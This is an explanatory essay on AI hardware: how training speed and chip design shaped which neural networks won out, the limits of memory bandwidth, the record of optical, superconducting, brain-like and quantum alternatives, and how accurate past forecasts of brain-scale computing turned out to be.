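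Recurrent networks do much better when researchers speed up their training and update their design. *ParaRNN* (Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) showed how to train them on all the words at once. The method guesses the network's internal state after every word, then corrects all the guesses together. Three rounds of correction were enough, and the method was up to 665 times as fast as going word by word. This let the team at Apple train recurrent networks with about 7 billion weights.

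They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better:

| Network | Type | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba2 | State-space model | 8.62 |
| ParaLSTM | Recurrent | 9.16 |
| ParaGRU | Recurrent | 9.19 |
| Transformer | Transformer | 9.55 |

These networks differ from the recurrent networks of the 1990s because Danieli and colleagues simplified their internal connections to make the method practical, and borrowed other components from transformers and Mamba. The results don't show that these networks would beat transformers at the scale of today's leading systems, but they do suggest that recurrent networks could have improved a lot more if training them had been faster. Hardware probably influenced which idea researchers spent the several years after 2017 improving, even if it didn't make a worse idea win that year.

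Mamba, a family of state-space models, shows how hardware can influence a design as it develops. State-space models also read text in order, but they update their internal state by a simpler rule that GPUs can calculate in parallel. In *The Hyperscale Lottery*, Geens, De Schouwer and colleagues (2026) argue that each new version has suited data centres more and small devices less. Mamba-3 does more arithmetic for each number it loads, which helps a GPU serve many users at once. On a simulated chip for small devices, it takes 22 per cent longer than Mamba-2 to process one user's prompt when both models have 880 million weights, and 48 per cent longer when both have 15 million. However, Mamba-2 was slightly faster than the original Mamba on the same chip, even though its designers had also adapted it to GPUs.

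Software, too, can favour established designs. *Scaling State-Space Models on Multiple GPUs with Tensor Parallelism* (2026) points out that most of the mature tools for running models on several GPUs are designed around transformers. Anyone who wants to try a different design has to adapt them first.

But *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) argues that researchers can also influence hardware. Google designed the TPU around the neural networks it already used, and in July 2016 LSTMs made up 29 per cent of the TPU's workload. The transformer came later and suited chips already on the market, and its success then gave chipmakers a reason to design for it. Luck matters most at the beginning, because once an idea is profitable, companies will pay for hardware that suits it.

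### Moving data between 100,000 chips

Faster arithmetic made moving data a bigger problem. The first TPU could do about 1,350 multiplications in the time it took to load one byte from its main memory. One of Google's LSTMs did only 64 for each byte of weights, so it could use at most about 5 per cent of the chip's peak speed. Memory speed limited four of the six programs that Jouppi and colleagues tested. They calculated that giving the TPU the GPU's faster memory would have tripled its actual speed.

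High-bandwidth memory has helped, but arithmetic has sped up too. Nvidia's P100 of 2016 could do about 29 16-bit operations in the time it took to load one byte, while the H100 of 2022 can do about 300. The B200 has roughly the same ratio as the H100, because arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth both more than doubled.

This matters most when a language model generates text. A typical model uses all its weights to produce each word or part of a word. If it has 70 billion weights of one byte each, an H100 takes about 21 milliseconds to load them and less than a tenth of a millisecond to do the arithmetic. With one user, the chip would be idle more than 99 per cent of the time. It can use the same weights for several hundred users at once, which is much more efficient, but each user still has to wait for the weights to load.

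Training spreads a model and its examples over many chips, which have to combine their results before the next step. An H100 GPU can read its own memory at 3,350 gigabytes per second, but it can send data to other GPUs in the same server at only 450, and typically to other servers at only 50. Engineers therefore try to keep the parts of a model that exchange the most data in the same server, and to send results between servers while the chips are still calculating. Nvidia now sells racks that connect 72 GPUs as if they were in one server.

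Even so, a lot of the computing power goes to waste. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,000 H100s in 2024, it got about 40 per cent of their theoretical peak speed. Faults stopped the training about once every three hours, and one faulty chip could hold up all the others. A cluster of 100,000 chips with the same fault rate per chip would stop about every half hour. It would also lose half its speed, by Amdahl's law, if 0.001 per cent of the work had to be done on one chip at a time.

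## Have optical, superconducting, brain-like or quantum computers become real alternatives?

From 1994, NASA, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and others sponsored workshops on how to reach a petaflop/s sooner than ordinary silicon would allow. Carlsmith later judged that this speed was more likely than not enough to match the brain. In *Findings and Recommendations from the Petaflops Workshop Series*, Thomas Sterling (1997) reported that a petaflop/s machine would be feasible by 2015 to 2020, or by 2007 if engineers adopted very different technologies. He also asked whether those technologies could "really outpace the CMOS stampede".

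The most ambitious proposal was the Hybrid Technology Multithreaded (HTMT) computer. Its processors would use superconducting circuits cooled to 4 kelvin with liquid helium. Optical fibres would connect the layers of memory, and lasers would store a million bits at a time as holograms in a light-sensitive material. In *A Design Analysis of a Hybrid Technology Multithreaded Architecture*, Sterling and Bergman (1999) thought the machine would be feasible by 2007, and possibly by 2004, while conventional machines would not reach the same performance until 2010 to 2015.

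Nobody built it. The first computer to pass a petaflop/s was Roadrunner, a silicon machine that IBM made for Los Alamos National Laboratory, according to TOP500's *No. 1 system from June 2008 to June 2009*.

| | HTMT (planned) | Roadrunner (built) |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 2004 to 2007 | 2008 |
| Main processors | 4,096 superconducting | 12,240 silicon |
| Clock | 50 to 100 gigahertz | 3.2 gigahertz |
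| Speed of each processor | About 250 gigaflop/s | About 100 gigaflop/s |
| Power | 2.6 megawatts | 2.3 megawatts |

Roadrunner's power figure, from the Los Alamos fact sheet *First to Break the petaFLOPS Barrier*, is not quite comparable with HTMT's. HTMT's disks would have used over 1.5 megawatts, so the rest of the machine might have needed about half as much power as Roadrunner.

### Why silicon got there first

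HTMT's designers relied on very fast clocks. But in *Dynamic adaptive parallel architecture integrates advanced technologies for petaflops-scale computing*, Sterling (2000) conceded that silicon could fit about a hundred times as much logic on a chip of the same size, which roughly cancelled a hundredfold advantage in clock speed. Roadrunner's main processors did 32 calculations per clock tick, while a superconducting processor running at 60 gigahertz would have needed only about four per tick to reach its target.

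Rising clock speeds seem to explain the smaller part of silicon's success. The first machine to pass a teraflop/s, in 1997, used 200-megahertz processors. Roadrunner was a thousand times as fast with a clock only 16 times as fast, so the remaining factor of about 60 came from doing more at once. DeBenedictis (2008), in *Frontiers of Extreme Computing 2007*, instead credits silicon's success largely to rising clock speeds, which programmers could exploit with no extra effort.

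Silicon also had other customers. Roadrunner's main processor was a variant of the chip in Sony's PlayStation 3, and Los Alamos National Laboratory says that off-the-shelf components made the machine much cheaper than a one-of-a-kind design. Linux Journal's *The Roadrunner Supercomputer* gives the price as $110 million. An expert panel estimated in the NSA's *Superconducting Technology Assessment* (2005) that superconducting circuits needed another $372 million to $437 million of development before anyone could start designing a petaflop/s machine. The panel expected no commercial demand that would help pay for this.

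### Superconducting logic

The switch in these superconducting circuits is a Josephson junction, two superconductors separated by a very thin barrier. When the current through it passes a threshold, the junction emits a voltage pulse lasting about a trillionth of a second and then becomes superconducting again. A pulse between two clock ticks stands for 1, and no pulse stands for 0. Sterling and Bergman calculated that such circuits would use about a hundredth as much power as silicon, even including refrigeration.

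HTMT's processors would have run faster than data could reach them. At 100 gigahertz, a signal travels only about a millimetre per clock cycle, and the processors would have waited about 16,000 cycles for data from main memory. The refrigerated chamber also needed at least 8 million connections to the outside, and metal wires would have let heat in.

The NSA panel found that nobody had designed a processor chip for HTMT. Engineers on a follow-up project made one, with 63,107 junctions and a planned clock of 20 gigahertz, but had shown only parts of it working when the project ended. A simpler Japanese chip worked, performing 250 million 8-bit operations per second. The panel, largely made up of superconductivity specialists, still thought the technology was ready for heavy investment.

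An outside review, *Superconducting Computing* (Eardley, Garwin and colleagues, 2012), came to the opposite conclusion and advised against building a petaflop/s superconducting processor. It was written for JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government. The reviewers estimated that each superconducting switching operation uses 0.1 attojoules (10⁻¹⁹ joules), against 100 attojoules in silicon. But a commercial refrigerator uses about 300 watts to remove one watt of heat at 4 kelvin, which raises the superconducting figure to 30 attojoules. For a complete logic gate, the saving was less than twofold. They found a much larger advantage in moving data, since a superconducting wire loses almost no energy. But each memory cell took up about 200 square micrometres, tens of thousands of times the area of an ordinary one.

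The US intelligence agencies' research arm paid for further work anyway. HPCwire's *How the US Could Achieve Superconducting Supercomputing in Five Years* (2014) reported projections for superconducting machines of one petaflop/s for 25 kilowatts and 100 petaflop/s for 200 kilowatts, including cooling. That is 40 and 500 gigaflop/s per watt, compared with 5.27 for the most efficient supercomputer at the time. Nobody has built either machine. LineShine, the silicon machine now at the top of the TOP500 list, reaches about 52 gigaflop/s per watt, which is more than projected for the smaller superconducting machine and about a tenth of the figure for the larger one.

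The best evidence for superconducting computers now comes from designs that switch the junctions more gradually. In 2021 Christopher Ayala and colleagues at Yokohama National University described a 4-bit processor with more than 20,000 junctions. They estimated that it used about an eightieth as much energy as a comparable silicon chip, including the energy for cooling. The data-processing part ran at 2.5 gigahertz, so the design gave up most of the technology's earlier speed advantage. In 2025 the American start-up Snowcap Compute claimed that its planned chips would do 25 times as much work per watt as the best silicon, but it had not yet made them.

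### Computing with light

An optical processor represents numbers by the brightness or phase of light. A component changes each beam in proportion to a weight, and a detector adds up the beams that reach it. The processor can multiply a list of numbers by a matrix in the time light takes to cross the chip, and the light loses little energy on the way.

The most complete demonstration of an optical processor came from Lightmatter, an American company, in a 2025 *Nature* paper. The processor ran standard neural networks for recognising images, processing text and playing Atari games, with accuracy close to that of electronic chips on many tasks. It performed 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second on about 80 watts, or 8 × 10¹¹ operations per joule. An H100's peak is 1.4 × 10¹² operations per joule, so the optical processor was less efficient, though its technology was much younger.

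Most of the difficulty lies outside the optics. Lightmatter's processor has about a million optical components but 50 billion transistors, because electronics still has to store the weights, convert numbers to light and back, and do the steps between multiplications. Larger grids need fewer conversions per multiplication. A grid with *n* inputs and *n* outputs does *n*² multiplications for 2*n* conversions, or *n*/2 per conversion, so a 128-by-128 grid does 64 multiplications per conversion. But larger grids also lose more light and are harder to keep accurate.

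Higher precision also takes more energy. Light arrives as photons, and random variation in their number limits how small a difference in light level a detector can distinguish. Halving the relative error adds one bit of precision but requires four times as many photons, so four extra bits require 256 times as much light.

Faster multiplication also does little to speed up a processor that is waiting for data from memory. In the earlier example of an H100 generating text for one user, keeping the same memory but using an optical multiplier that took no time would reduce the total time by less than half a per cent.

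Microsoft researchers tried to avoid most of the conversions. Their machine, also described in *Nature* in 2025, sends signals repeatedly around a loop of optical and analog electronic parts until they stabilize, and only then converts the result to digital form. They projected an efficiency of about 500 trillion 8-bit operations per second per watt, over a hundred times that of a GPU, but the machine they built handled 256 weights at a time.

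Light has worked far better for carrying data than for calculating. Google's TPU v4 supercomputers connect 4,096 chips with optical switches that can rearrange the network, and in 2025 Nvidia announced switches with optical components built into the same package as the switch chip. HTMT's designers were right about optical links. Engineers could adopt them one connection at a time, without replacing processors or rewriting programs.

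### Calculating inside the memory

Analog in-memory computing avoids loading weights by computing where they are stored. It uses a crossbar, the same grid of wires that the molecular-electronics researchers chose, with an adjustable resistor at each crossing. The resistor's conductance represents a weight, and the voltage on the input wire represents a number. By Ohm's law, the current through the resistor is the product of the two. The currents on each output wire add up by themselves, so the grid performs a matrix multiplication.

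In 2023 IBM researchers reported a chip with 64 such grids, each 256 by 256. In its less precise mode, the chip did 9.76 trillion 8-bit operations per joule, over three times the H100's peak. In its more precise mode it did 2.48 trillion, slightly below the H100's peak. The chip was made with an older manufacturing process, so a modern version should do better. But this chip's advantage over the H100 depended on accepting more errors.

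The resistors also drift over time, and no two behave exactly alike. Büchel and colleagues at IBM suggested a remedy in *Analog Foundation Models* (2025). They retrained language models with up to 3.8 billion weights while adding simulated noise, and the models then performed about as well as ordinary ones with 4-bit weights. They simulated this on GPUs and did not test it on an analog chip. The same year, researchers at Peking University reported another remedy, a circuit that gets a rough answer quickly, then repeatedly calculates the remaining error and corrects it. It reached 24-bit precision, but only on 16-by-16 matrices.

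Both remedies suit running trained networks better than training them, because training changes the weights at every step. Changing a resistor accurately is slow, and some kinds wear out. Capacity is also a problem, since the 64 grids on IBM's chip hold about 4 million weights in total. A model with 70 billion would need almost 17,000 such chips.

### Brain-like chips

Neuromorphic chips imitate the brain by keeping memory next to the circuits that use it and by having artificial neurons communicate through brief signals called spikes. A neuron uses little energy when it isn't sending spikes.

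Intel's Hala Point, delivered to Sandia National Laboratories in 2024, is among the largest brain-like computers. It has 1.15 billion artificial neurons and uses up to 2,600 watts. Intel claimed more than 15 trillion 8-bit operations per joule, about five times the H100's peak. It obtained that figure using random input and a network with nine-tenths of its connections removed and only about a tenth of its neurons active. This fairly demonstrates what the chip does well, but a company can't expect the same gain from a network it hasn't thinned out.

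Abreu and colleagues (2025) ran a more relevant test in *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, adapting a language model with 370 million weights to the chip used in Hala Point. Their preliminary results suggested up to three times the speed of a transformer on a small GPU, with half the energy. However, the comparison changed both the model and the hardware, and the GPU was meant for portable devices.

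Training is harder because a spike either happens or doesn't. Backpropagation works by finding how a small change in each weight would affect the result, and most small changes have no effect on whether a neuron fires. Researchers get round this by treating the response as smooth during training. They usually train on GPUs. A Chinese team also used GPUs to train SpikingBrain, a pair of brain-inspired language models with 7 billion and 76 billion weights that it announced in 2025.

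### Recovering energy, and using noise

An ordinary AND gate turns two input bits into one output bit, so you can't always work out the inputs from the output. Reversible gates keep enough information to run backwards. In 1973, Charles Bennett of IBM showed that a computer could do any calculation reversibly. It would save its intermediate results, copy the answer, then run the calculation in reverse to return its working memory to its original state. Since this erases no information, the Landauer limit doesn't apply.

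Present chips use far more energy than the limit, so reversible computing would first help by recovering energy that ordinary switching wastes. A conventional chip discards the charge on a wire each time the wire switches from 1 to 0. A reversible chip can return most of that energy to an oscillating circuit, provided it moves the charge slowly. If *R* is the resistance, *C* the capacitance and *V* the voltage, ordinary switching loses ½*CV*² and gradual switching over a time *t* loses about *CV*² × *RC*/*t*. Making *t* equal to 20*RC* would cut the loss to a tenth. But the chip would be slower, so its owner would need more chips to do the same work in the same time.

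In the workshop abstract that DeBenedictis included, IBM's Thomas Theis wrote that careful studies in the 1990s had found no advantage over other low-power designs when reversible circuits were built from ordinary transistors, and that a new kind of switch would be necessary. Vaire, a British-American start-up, is nevertheless building reversible circuits from ordinary transistors. In 2025 it reported that its first test chip had recovered more energy than the recovery circuits used. The net saving was less than twofold, but the company has spoken of an eventual 4,000-fold gain.

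Probabilistic or "thermodynamic" chips use electrical noise, which other chips spend energy suppressing. Their basic element flickers between 0 and 1, and its neighbours influence how much time it spends in each state. A network of these elements produces random samples from a probability distribution, which a GPU has to do by generating random numbers and doing arithmetic. *An Efficient Probabilistic Hardware Architecture for Diffusion-like Models* (Jelinčič and colleagues at the start-up Extropic, 2025) estimated that such a chip could match a GPU at generating small black-and-white pictures of clothing with about a ten-thousandth of the energy.

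Extropic had tested the random-bit circuit in silicon but only simulated the complete system. The task is also tiny by current standards, and the paper doesn't show that the method would work for large language models. Physical machines of this kind have been even smaller. Normal Computing's prototype, described in *Nature Communications* in 2025, had eight noisy circuits and could invert an 8-by-8 matrix.

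### Quantum computers

A quantum computer stores information in qubits, and *n* qubits can be in a combination of 2ⁿ states. Each state has an amplitude, a number that determines how likely a measurement is to find that state. A quantum algorithm changes the amplitudes so that those of wrong answers cancel out. This works extremely well for a few kinds of problem, such as factoring large numbers and simulating molecules, because their mathematical structure allows the cancellation.

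Google has made progress in building quantum computers. In 2024 it showed on a 105-qubit chip that spreading one unit of information over more qubits reduced errors. Large quantum computers will require this. In 2025 it reported a calculation that took about two hours, which Google estimated would have taken the Frontier supercomputer about three years. The calculation concerned the behaviour of a quantum system, so it suited the hardware unusually well.

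Neural networks don't offer quantum computers the same opportunity. Suppose one layer multiplies a list of a million numbers by a million-by-million matrix of weights. Twenty qubits have enough amplitudes to represent the list, but the computer still has to load a trillion weights, which takes about as many steps as the whole multiplication on an ordinary computer. Measuring the qubits then gives only one 20-bit result instead of a million outputs, and destroys the rest. Qubits also evolve linearly between measurements, whereas a neural network needs a non-linear step after each layer.

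Harrow, Hassidim and Lloyd (2009) found a quantum method that can solve systems of linear equations exponentially faster, but only if the data is already in quantum form, the matrix has suitable properties, and the user needs only a summary of the solution. In 2018, Ewin Tang showed that one of the best-known machine-learning applications, a method for recommending products, loses its exponential advantage if an ordinary computer has similarly convenient access to the data.

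Quantum computers are also slow at arithmetic. *Disentangling Hype from Practicality* (Hoefler, Häner and Troyer, 2023) estimates that a future machine with 10,000 error-corrected qubits would do about 10,000 16-bit operations per second, compared with roughly 200 trillion for a single GPU. A quantum algorithm that needs only the square root of the usual number of steps, as many search algorithms do, would have to run for far too long before it overtook the GPU.

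Proponents of quantum machine learning mostly accept this and look for other uses. Huang and colleagues (2022) showed that a quantum computer can learn some properties of a physical system from exponentially fewer experiments if it receives the system's quantum state directly instead of loading ordinary data. Liu, Arunachalam and Temme (2021) proved that a quantum computer could learn a certain classification task that ordinary computers can't, assuming that a well-known problem in number theory is as hard as mathematicians think. But they built the task around that problem, so the proof is little evidence of a similar advantage in recognising pictures or predicting words. Others hope that quantum simulations of molecules will supply training data for conventional AI.

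Results on more ordinary tasks have been poor. Bowles, Ahmed and Schuld (2024) simulated 12 popular quantum models on small classification problems, and standard non-quantum methods generally did better. Removing entanglement, the quantum connection between qubits, often made no difference or improved the results. These findings give no reason to expect an advantage on larger machines, though small simulations can't rule one out.

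### What would count as a real alternative?

A convincing test would be to train a competitive AI model at a lower total cost than on the best accelerators then on sale. The total should include the chips, memory, cooling, electricity, failed runs and engineers' time. For a chip meant only to run trained models, the test would be a lower cost per answer at the same quality and speed. None of the demonstrations above comes close to passing either test.

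Low-energy hardware also has to be cheap to be a real alternative. A chip that cost as much as an H100 and used no power would save its owner only about 9 per cent over five years, according to Ho and colleagues' figures. Such a chip would be worth more to a company that can't get more electricity for its data centre, which is probably the best commercial argument for the low-energy routes.

Moravec's catch-up rule applies to these chips too. If the energy efficiency of accelerators keeps improving at Epoch AI's rate of 40 per cent a year, a design that starts with a tenfold advantage and takes five years to reach the market would be less than twice as efficient by the time it arrived, and its customers would still have to rewrite their software.

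## How accurate were forecasts of when brain-scale hardware would arrive?

The supercomputer forecasts of the 1990s came true without needing any of these alternatives to ordinary chips to succeed. Bostrom and Moravec both correctly predicted when brain-scale supercomputers would arrive. Moravec's date for a $1,000 machine looks far too early unless a graphics card counts as the computer, in which case it looks right. Kurzweil expected more computing for the same money, and his forecast was too high by a factor of about 30.

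The earliest forecasts in the table come from Moravec's recollections in *Robot Predictions Evolution* and from his book *Mind Children* (1988). Kurzweil made his in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). The clock-speed forecast comes from the 2001 edition of the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, which the chip industry wrote to coordinate its research. Supercomputer speeds are results on the TOP500 test, and for personal machines the table counts a graphics card's peak speed. Prices are in dollars from the year of each forecast.

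| Forecast by | What | When | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, late 1970s | 10¹² operations per second in a supercomputer | In about 20 years | 1997 |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ for $10 million | Before 2010 | By 2004 |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ for $1,000 | By 2030 | About 2017 |
| Bostrom, 1997 | 10¹⁴ in the fastest supercomputer | 2004 to 2008 | 2005 |
| Bostrom, 1997 | 10¹⁷ in the fastest supercomputer | 2015 to 2024 | 2018 |
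| Bostrom, 2000 | 10¹⁵ in IBM's Blue Gene | About 2005 | 2008, in another IBM machine |
| Moravec, 1998 | A chip with over 100,000 MIPS | About 2008 | About 2010 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ for $1,000 | 2020s | 2018 to 2025, depending on number format |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ bytes of memory in the same machine | 2020s | Thousands of times too little so far |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10¹⁶ for $4,000 | 2019 | About 36 times too slow |
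| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10¹⁶ for $1,000 | 2020 to 2025 | About 30 times too slow in 2023 |
| Industry roadmap, 2001 | 11.5-gigahertz clocks | 2010 | Under 4 gigahertz in desktop computers |
| Cotra, 2020 | A $1 billion training run | 2025 | About $0.5 billion |

### Supercomputers arrived on time

Bostrom started from the fastest machine of December 1997, which performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second. He gave two dates for reaching each target, one assuming that speed doubled every 12 months and one assuming every 18. IBM's Blue Gene/L passed 10¹⁴ in the first half of 2005. China's Sunway TaihuLight almost reached 10¹⁷ on the TOP500 test in 2016, with 93 petaflop/s, though its theoretical peak was 125. IBM's Summit passed 10¹⁷ in 2018. From 1997 to 2018, the top speed doubled about every 15 months, in the middle of Bostrom's range.

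Governments kept to this schedule mostly because computing got cheaper, rather than by spending more. Summit reportedly cost about $200 million, or about $130 million in 1997 dollars, compared with $94 million for the machine the US government had on order when Bostrom wrote. Speed per inflation-adjusted dollar therefore rose about 30,000-fold, doubling every 16 or 17 months.

Bostrom's shortest-range forecast, which he took from IBM's five-year plan for Blue Gene, was the one he got wrong. A 20-year trend turned out to be a better guide than IBM's plan.

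Progress has slowed since. LineShine, the fastest machine of 2026, is 18 times as fast as Summit was eight years earlier, so speed doubled about every 23 months.

Bostrom also allowed AI researchers up to ten more years to get comparable hardware, so they should have had 10¹⁴ operations per second by 2018 at the latest. A single V100 accelerator reached that speed in 2017, using 16-bit numbers. The delay had disappeared by 2024, when Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s with a combined 16-bit peak of about 1.6 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, far above Bostrom's upper estimate for the brain.

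### The $1,000 brain

In *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) forecast that computers would reach his target of 100 million MIPS in the 2020s. He reported that computing power had doubled every two years from the 1950s to the 1970s, every 18 months in the 1980s, and every year by the late 1990s. A personal computer costing a few thousand dollars did about 100 MIPS in 1997, so his target was a million times higher, or 20 doublings away. Doubling every year would have reached it in 2017, and doubling every 18 months would have reached it in 2027. His forecast of the 2020s therefore allowed for the pace to slow again.

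His $1,000 is worth about $2,000 today. In 2025 that would have bought a computer with a good desktop processor, 32 gigabytes of memory and an Nvidia RTX 5080 graphics card, which cost $999 at launch. A 16-core processor running at 5 gigahertz and completing four instructions per core per clock cycle does 320,000 MIPS.

| | Moravec's target | Desktop processor | RTX 5080 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per second | 10¹⁴ | 3.2 × 10¹¹ | 5.6 × 10¹³ (32-bit) or 2.3 × 10¹⁴ (16-bit) |
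| Memory in bytes | 10¹⁴ | 3.2 × 10¹⁰ | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ |
| Bytes for each operation per second | 1 | 0.1 | 0.0003 or less |

The graphics card reaches about half of Moravec's target with 32-bit numbers and more than twice the target with 16-bit ones. The processor is about 300 times too slow. Ordinary processors ran at 100 MIPS in 1997 and have since doubled in speed only about every 2.3 years. At that rate, they would reach the target in the 2040s.

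Whether the card's column or the processor's is the fairer test depends on the kind of work the brain does. By the convention Moravec used for Deep Blue, the card's figure applies only to the kind of work it is good at. But Moravec based his estimate of the brain on detecting edges and motion in images, which means doing the same simple arithmetic at every point, and graphics cards do that extremely well. If the rest of the brain's work resembles the retina's, as his estimate assumes, most of the card's figure should count. If that work involves more irregular steps, such as following long chains of conditions, the processor's figure is closer to the truth.

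Moravec later became more cautious. In 2009, a few years after clock speeds stalled, he said a $1,000 brain-scale machine was still 20 to 30 years away (2029 to 2039), according to Luke Muehlhauser's 2016 review of AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy. His original date now looks more accurate than his revised range, at least for arithmetic performance.

### The missing memory

Moravec expected the same machine to have 100 million megabytes (10¹⁴ bytes) of memory, assuming that each of the brain's synapses stores about one byte. The 2025 computer has about 1/3,000 of that in its main memory and about 1/6,000 on its graphics card.

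Moravec had based this on a long-standing pattern. From the 1940s to the 1990s, computers had about one byte of memory for each operation per second, so they took roughly a second to run once through everything in memory. He thought customers kept the ratio constant by spending their next dollar on either speed or memory, whichever would help more. Apple's first Macintosh, with half a MIPS and an eighth of a megabyte, seemed very fast but could run only small programs. The last model with the same speed had four megabytes and was intolerably slow.

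The ratio stopped holding partly because memory became harder to improve. A computer's main memory stores each bit as electric charge on a tiny capacitor, which has to hold enough charge for the chip to detect. A smaller capacitor holds less charge, so manufacturers had to save space by making capacitors ever taller and thinner. Moravec had expected memory chips with tens of billions of bits within about a decade. The slower flash chips used for storage reached that capacity on time, but main-memory chips reached 16 billion bits only in about 2018, a decade late. Processors met his forecast for the same period about two years late.

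Customers also began to want more processing speed for each megabyte of memory, because programs that draw pictures or multiply matrices do many calculations with each number they store. Moravec mentioned that audio and video processors had many MIPS for each megabyte, but he treated them as exceptions. Graphics chips, one of these exceptions, became the main hardware for AI.

A buyer can still get 10¹⁴ bytes cheaply by using much slower storage. Five 20-terabyte hard disks cost about $1,500 to $2,000 in 2024, but reading them in full takes most of a day instead of Moravec's one second. The same capacity in main memory would have cost about $300,000 in mid-2025, before a shortage raised prices.

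The change also undermines Bostrom's argument that memory would not be a bottleneck. His neuron-by-neuron simulation needs 0.01 bytes of memory for each operation per second. The Frontier supercomputer has slightly less than that, and the RTX 5080 has at most a thirtieth of that. This may not delay AI, since one byte per synapse is a guess and AI need not copy every synapse. A language model with 70 billion one-byte weights takes up less than a thousandth of the memory in Moravec's figure.

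### Kurzweil's accelerating curve

Kurzweil set a target at least a hundred times higher than Moravec's and expected hardware to reach it sooner. In 1999 he predicted that a $4,000 device would perform 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second by 2019. *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019), a blog post that quotes the forecast, converts the price to about $6,000 and correctly says that nothing at that price came close. But it overstates the miss by treating a 3.2-gigahertz clock as about 3 billion operations per second. Five Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti cards would have cost about $6,000 and done roughly 5.5 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per second.

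*The Singularity Is Near* lowers the target to 10¹⁶ operations per second and gives three dates for when $1,000 would buy it: around 2020 in one passage, 2025 in another based on a chart, and 2023 in a calculation in the appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005). By 2023, $1,000 in 2005 money was equivalent to about $1,560, roughly the launch price of an RTX 4090, which peaks at 3.3 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per second.

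The appendix uses this formula for *S*, the calculations per second that $1,000 buys:

log₁₀ *S* = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.

Ordinary exponential growth has a constant doubling time, but in Kurzweil's forecast the doubling time shrinks from about 14 months in 2005 to 11 months in 2023. He reasoned that better computers help engineers design still better ones, while spending on computing also grows exponentially. He assumed that computing power rises in proportion to engineers' knowledge, which leaves out the possibility that each further improvement takes more knowledge than the last.

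Kurzweil had some evidence for acceleration. In *Merging of Mind and Machine*, published in Scientific American, he claimed that computing speed per dollar doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. But the acceleration stopped. His formula implies that a dollar should have bought about 220,000 times as much computing in 2023 as in 2005. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he puts the actual gain at about 11,200 times, a twentieth as much, and the current doubling time at about 16 months.

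This matters even more for Kurzweil's later dates. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs how he arrived at 2045 for the "singularity", when he expects machine intelligence to transform human life. In his argument, $1,000 buys 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s and 10²⁶ by the mid-2040s, which would require price-performance to double about every five months.

If Kurzweil has lowered his estimate of the brain's speed to 10¹⁴ calculations per second, his 2020 date is correct, because a $1,200 card passed that speed in 2018. But his original forecast of price-performance was still wrong.

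### Clocks faster than 10 gigahertz

One of the worst forecasts came from the chip industry's own experts. They predicted in their 2001 roadmap that the fastest circuits on a processor would run at about 11.5 gigahertz in 2010 and nearly 29 gigahertz in 2016. Desktop processors were still below 4 gigahertz in 2010, and the fastest of 2024 reached 6.2 gigahertz only briefly.

Clock speeds had risen in the 1990s because transistors switched faster and because designers divided each instruction into more and shorter steps, so that less had to happen in each tick. The later Pentium 4 chips used 31 steps. Extra steps use more power and waste more work whenever the processor mispredicts what the program will do next. Once smaller transistors no longer kept power under control, neither method could continue. In 2004 Intel cancelled the Pentium 4's planned successor and turned to chips with several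 cores.

The roadmap failed because it projected clock speed, which is only one way to make computers faster. Bostrom and Moravec projected total computing power, so their forecasts could still hold when the gains came from more processors instead of faster clocks.

### Cotra's prices and budgets

In her 2020 report, Cotra forecast how much computation a company could afford for a single training run. She assumed that a dollar bought roughly 10¹⁷ operations in 2020 and that this amount would double every two and a half years. She also assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and that spending would then double every two years until it approached 1 per cent of the US economy.

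Cotra's forecast implied that by 2025 a dollar would buy 4 × 10¹⁷ operations, and $1 billion would buy 4 × 10²⁶. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, released that year, took 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The two totals are close because two errors partly cancelled out. Epoch AI put the cost of training Grok 4 at about $490 million, half of what Cotra assumed, but each dollar bought about two and a half times as much computation as she expected.

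### How far can anyone trust a trend?

Forecasters can test a method by hindcasting, which means fitting a trend using only the data available in some past year and comparing its predictions with what happened next. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy et al., 2013) used hindcasting to compare six formulas for how costs fall, across 62 technologies ranging from chemicals to computer memory.

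Wright's law, by which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles, gave the most accurate forecasts. A generalised Moore's law, by which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, was almost as accurate. The two are hard to tell apart because production usually grows exponentially. Muehlhauser cites a separate 2012 review of past technology forecasts by Carie Mullins, which found that extrapolating from data usually worked better than asking experts.

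Doyne Farmer and François Lafond calculated how wrong such forecasts are likely to be in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016). They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by an average amount, the drift, plus a random surprise. If the surprises have a standard deviation of *K*, and a forecaster estimates the drift from *m* years of data, the error *τ* years ahead has a variance of

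*K*² × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*).

The first term comes from the yearly surprises, which accumulate. The second comes from estimating the drift slightly wrong, an error that the forecaster repeats every year. The typical error grows with the square root of time over short horizons, and in proportion to time once the horizon is much longer than the period the data cover.

Suppose a forecaster in 1998 has 50 years of data on price-performance, which doubles every 18 months on average, and wants to predict 2023. If *K* is 0.3, growth in a typical year is about 30 per cent better or worse than average. The variance is 0.09 × (25 + 12.5), or about 3.4, and the standard deviation is 1.84. The central forecast is a 100,000-fold improvement. The 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard deviations either way, a factor of about 37, so it runs from roughly 2,800-fold to 3.8 million-fold. At 18 months per doubling,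 a 37-fold improvement takes about eight years.

Farmer and Lafond also found that surprises tend to persist, so a good year tends to be followed by another. With the typical persistence they estimated, the interval in this example widens to a factor of about 140, or more than ten years either way.

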